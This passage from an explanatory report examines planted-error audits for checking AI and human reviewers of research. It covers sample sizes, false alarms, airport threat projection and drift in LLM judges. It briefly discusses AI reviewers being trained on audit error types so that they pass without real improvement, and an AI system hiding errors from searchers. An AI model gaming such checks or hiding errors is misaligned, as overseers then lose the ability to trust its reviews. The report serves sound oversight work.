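Routine tests missed a real decline at Anthropic in April 2026, although these were product tests that did not use planted errors. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a prompt instruction that Anthropic added to keep the coding agent's answers short. Anthropic released the change because several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. One test in a broader set run later showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction four days after its release.

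### How much an alarm reveals

An invented example shows how unequal the two results are. Suppose checking for hard errors gets worse in 20% of quarters, and the easy rate also falls in half of those quarters. The laboratory plants enough errors to detect a real fall in the easy rate 80% of the time. When the easy rate has not changed, chance produces an apparent fall 2.5% of the time.

Over 1,000 quarters, the audit would raise about 102 alarms, and checking would have got worse in about 82 of those quarters. An alarm therefore raises the probability that checking has got worse from 20% to 80%. The easy rate would look steady in the other 898 quarters, but checking would have got worse in about 118 of them, so a steady rate lowers the probability only to 13%.

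False alarms weaken the first result. If instructions or harder planted errors lowered the catch rate on easy errors in 5% of the quarters with no real decline in checking, about 62% of alarms would reflect a real decline. That is still ample reason to investigate an alarm.

How much reassurance a steady catch rate on easy errors provides depends mainly on what share of the causes of worse checking also affect easy errors. If nine in ten did, instead of half, a steady rate would lower the probability of worse checking to about 7%. Nobody has measured this share for research, and it would probably fall if AI systems adapted.

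### How many errors to plant

To detect a change between two periods, the laboratory needs about this many planted errors in each:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the catch rates before and after. The factor 7.85 gives 80% power (the chance of detecting a real change) at the 5% significance level (the chance of reporting a change when there is none). For a fall from 95% to 90%, n is 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025, or about 430.

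| Catch rate before | Catch rate after | Planted errors per period |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 430 |
| 95% | 85% | 140 |
| 95% | 80% | 70 |
| 90% | 85% | 680 |
| 80% | 75% | 1,090 |

Detecting a larger fall in the catch rate takes far fewer planted errors. A five-point fall is harder to detect from a lower starting rate, because catch rates vary more by chance when they are closer to 50%. Very easy errors are not necessarily the best choice, though, because the same loss of skill lowers the catch rate by different amounts depending on where it starts. The next table uses the earlier one-skill model to show what it takes to detect a loss of one unit of ability.

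| Catch rate before | Catch rate after | Planted errors per period |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 95% | 87.5% | 220 |
| 80% | 59.5% | 75 |
| 50% | 26.9% | 65 |
| 30% | 13.6% | 95 |

The laboratory would therefore need about a third as many planted errors to detect the loss if it used errors that reviewers catch 50% to 80% of the time instead of 95%. Very easy errors take less effort to make, but the laboratory needs more of them.

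A team of human reviewers that checks 100 papers a month, with one planted error in every fifth paper, would need more than 21 months to reach 430 errors, which is too slow for an early warning. Planting an error in every paper would cut this to just over four months but make errors much more common than usual. If the laboratory already knew its normal catch rate precisely from a long record, about 185 new errors would be enough.

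The calculation also assumes that catches are independent. If each paper contains four planted errors and a tired reviewer tends to miss several at once, the laboratory needs a larger sample. A correlation of 0.2 between catches in the same paper, for example, raises the required number by 60%, to about 690.

AI reviewers are much cheaper to test. At ten errors per paper, a test with 430 errors would need 43 papers per period. The best model in Litvak's test cost about $0.30 per paper, which comes to about $13 per period. The commercial tool Refine.ink, at about $50 per paper, would cost about $2,150. These figures exclude the work of making the errors and judging whether each review caught them. In the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, 35% of these judgments had to be rechecked against the full paper, mostly because the panel of models gave an uncertain verdict.

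An AI reviewer that keeps no memory between papers can also be tested on the same errors every period, so differences between sets of errors don't affect the comparison. If the reviewer newly misses 6% of the errors and newly catches 1%, about 220 errors are enough to detect the five-point fall in its catch rate.

Frequent testing creates another problem, because a laboratory that keeps checking for a fall in its catch rate will eventually find one by chance. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) studied this with AI judges, which are models that score the output of other AI systems. The common practice of testing for a change after every new item raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on data where nothing had changed.

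Li instead keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each new item multiplies the score by a factor that averages 1 if the judge is unchanged and tends to be larger if it has changed. In the simplest version, an unchanged judge's score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often someone checks it.

### The case for the audit

The best argument for the audit is that checking often fails in simple ways. Fortune (2026) reported that GPTZero had found 50 invented citations that reviewers had missed in papers under review at ICLR, a large AI conference. Weeks later, GPTZero found errors in papers that NeurIPS, another leading conference, had already accepted. Looking up a reference takes little skill. A laboratory that planted invented references would learn within days if its reviewers weren't looking them up.

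The result would also be hard to dispute, because the laboratory knows which errors it planted and where. By contrast, researchers can argue at length about whether a reviewer has understood a paper. The laboratory can score the reviews as soon as they arrive, whereas a screening programme may wait years to learn which cancers its radiologists missed.

Software can do most of the planting. In the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, an AI model proposed each edit, and a program accepted it only if the passage occurred exactly once in the source files, no citation key changed and the paper still compiled. The software could not handle seven of the 24 astrophysics papers short enough for the test.

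Where programs exist to catch simple errors, laboratories should use them. ICLR has hired GPTZero to check future submissions for invented citations, and a program that looks up every reference finds real errors as well as planted ones. The audit can still test whether the programs work and whether anyone acts on their reports.

A more serious objection is that a planted error could end up in the research. A colleague might build on a paper before anyone removes the error, and an AI system might copy it into dozens of other files. Airports avoid this problem by immediately revealing each projected threat on the screen. A laboratory could plant errors only in the copies it sends to reviewers, keep a list of every edit, and reveal the edits once the review is in. The reviewer should then check the original passages too, which adds work.

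### The case against the audit

A steady catch rate of 95% can make managers complacent, even if the audit's designers never meant it as proof of good checking. Netflix had a similar experience with AI judges that check short texts explaining why it recommends a film or series. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-week test in which at least three people rated each of about 300 texts a week. An alert would have gone off if a judge's agreement with the majority had fallen more than two standard deviations below the average rater's.

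No alert went off, but readers kept finding problems in the texts that the scores did not reflect. For example, some texts compared two stand-up specials that shared surface labels but came from very different cultural settings. A laboratory can likewise have experts read a sample of approved papers without telling them what to look for. This only partly answers the objection, because the experts will miss some hard errors too.

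Another objection is that easy errors become too easy. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the average catch rate on projected threats rose over four years. As screeners' scores became more alike, the number of threats per screener needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average catch rate approaches 90%.

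A laboratory can replace easy errors in the same way, but the new ones will lower its catch rate even if its reviewers are as good as before. It should therefore keep some of the old errors alongside the new ones for a while and measure the trend on the old ones.

The hardest objection to answer is that checkers may get better at catching planted errors without getting better at catching others. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or more familiar with the images, although the airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. Developers could also train an AI reviewer, deliberately or not, on the kinds of error that an audit uses. Litvak published all 100 planted errors and acknowledges that they are no longer useful as a test, but says it should be easy to repeat the exercise with ten new papers. Keeping the new errors private would prevent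 a reviewer from memorising them, but developers could still train it on the same kinds of error.

### Better designs

The table compares six changes to the basic audit by whether they would help the laboratory notice problems that it would otherwise miss.

| Change | Harder topics | Adapted research system | Lower threshold | Familiarity or special effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder of difficulties | Yes | No | No | No |
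| Planting without notice | No | No | No | Partly |
| Fresh kinds of error | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Fixed false-alarm rate | No | No | Yes | No |
| Natural errors found later | Yes, but late | Yes, but late | No | Yes |
| Errors hidden by an AI system | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |

The most useful addition would be a set of planted errors that range from easy to hard. Zubeldia and colleagues made altered copies that covered every type of error at three severities, and a laboratory could lay out its set the same way. The systems they tested generally caught more of the severe errors, but errors of different types could differ in difficulty at the same severity. A laboratory should therefore sort the errors by its own reviewers' catch rates. If the catch rate fell on errors of medium difficulty but held on easy ones, the laboratory would get a warning that an audit with only easy errors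 could not give.

Most of the work is in making hard errors that are fair. OpenAI estimated in 2026 that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a test of AI coding, were broken, some because the instructions left out something that the hidden tests required. A planted "error" that isn't wrong would count against a reviewer who was right to ignore it. Experts would have to check the harder errors, but the laboratory would need only 65 to 95 errors at each of those steps to detect a one-unit loss.

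Planting errors without notice means reviewers know the audit exists but not when it runs or which papers it uses. This limits extra effort during an audit, provided the edits don't stand out. Buser and colleagues mention a report that screeners sometimes recognise projected threats because they look artificial.

Planting new kinds of error tests whether skill at catching familiar ones carries over. If the catch rate rises on old errors but not on new ones of similar difficulty, familiarity is the likely reason. The laboratory can also base new errors on its research system's recent mistakes, which would help keep the audit relevant as the system adapts.

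To hold false alarms constant, the laboratory needs passages or papers it believes are sound. If an AI reviewer scores each suspected error, the laboratory can set the cutoff so that the reviewer objects to 5% of sound passages in every period, then compare catch rates across periods. It can't set a human reviewer's cutoff, but it can record unfounded objections alongside catches. But someone has to decide which objections are unfounded.

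Natural errors found later are the best check on whether the planted ones are realistic. Anthropic ran a small version of this check after a bug in Claude Code had passed several human and automated reviews, giving the faulty code changes to its automated reviewer again. With the related code available, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. A laboratory could keep every error found after approval, along with the version that reviewers saw, and test each new AI reviewer on the collection. The collection would still lack any errors that were never found.

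Airports calibrate projected threats with covert tests that use real items. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners caught 79% of the real items, so their higher catch rate on projected threats overstated how well they did on real ones. Higher scores on projected threats still predicted better results on the covert tests, even after adjusting for each test's complexity, and an early warning needs roughly that kind of predictive value.

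Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team have an AI system hide errors in research papers and another team search for them. This goes further because the system looks for errors that the searchers will miss. A laboratory could run this once or twice a year and use the missed errors as the hardest step of its ladder.

The exercise also has limits. A system that hides errors on request may choose different errors than one that has learned from its reviewers' approval. The teams must also know which claims are wrong, so they can't use questions that nobody can yet answer.

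Finally, a fixed set of test papers helps separate changes in the checker from changes in the work. Li has the current AI judge regularly re-score a set of items that people labeled at the start. Since the items never change, only a change in the judge can shift their scores. When Li replaced the judge with another version of the model, the method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. With a stricter scoring prompt, it did so in 110 of 120 runs.

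A laboratory could use both a fixed set of planted errors and errors planted in current papers. A lower catch rate on the fixed set would suggest that the AI reviewer had got worse, while a drop only on current papers would suggest that the topics or planted errors had become harder. Neither result would show whether the research system's own errors had become harder to catch. Fixed sets are less suitable for human reviewers, who would remember the errors.

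### Who runs such audits?

As of December 2026, no organisation appears to have published results from regular planted-error audits of AI-assisted research, though some may run them privately. No published study appears to track one research reviewer's catch rates on easy and hard errors over time, either.

The tests by Litvak and by Zubeldia and colleagues are one-off comparisons, although others can reuse the methods. Most checks of AI-written papers look for natural errors. Volunteers who reviewed the papers by Tang and colleagues compared claims with the code, logs and raw outputs, and most often found problems with experimental design. Such reviews find real faults but can't give a catch rate.

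Airport screening comes closest to a long-running audit. Buser and colleagues analysed four years of projected threats, but they had only two or three covert tests per screener, too few to track how well each person caught real items over time. The system at Netflix tracks the same AI judges from week to week, but it had run only during experiments and had never had to respond to a real decline. It also compares the judges with human raters on the same texts, so a week when both do worse doesn't set off an alert. A research audit could use the same kind of comparison, as long as the comparison group isn't getting worse for the same reason as the reviewers.

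The missing study would be fairly easy to do with an AI reviewer. Researchers could give it about 220 easy errors and 95 hard ones, then repeat the test after shortening the prompt, reducing the computing time, adding more papers to each session or changing the model. After each change, they could check whether the two catch rates fall together. Testing human reviewers would take much longer, and researchers would have to vary their workload enough to affect their checking.
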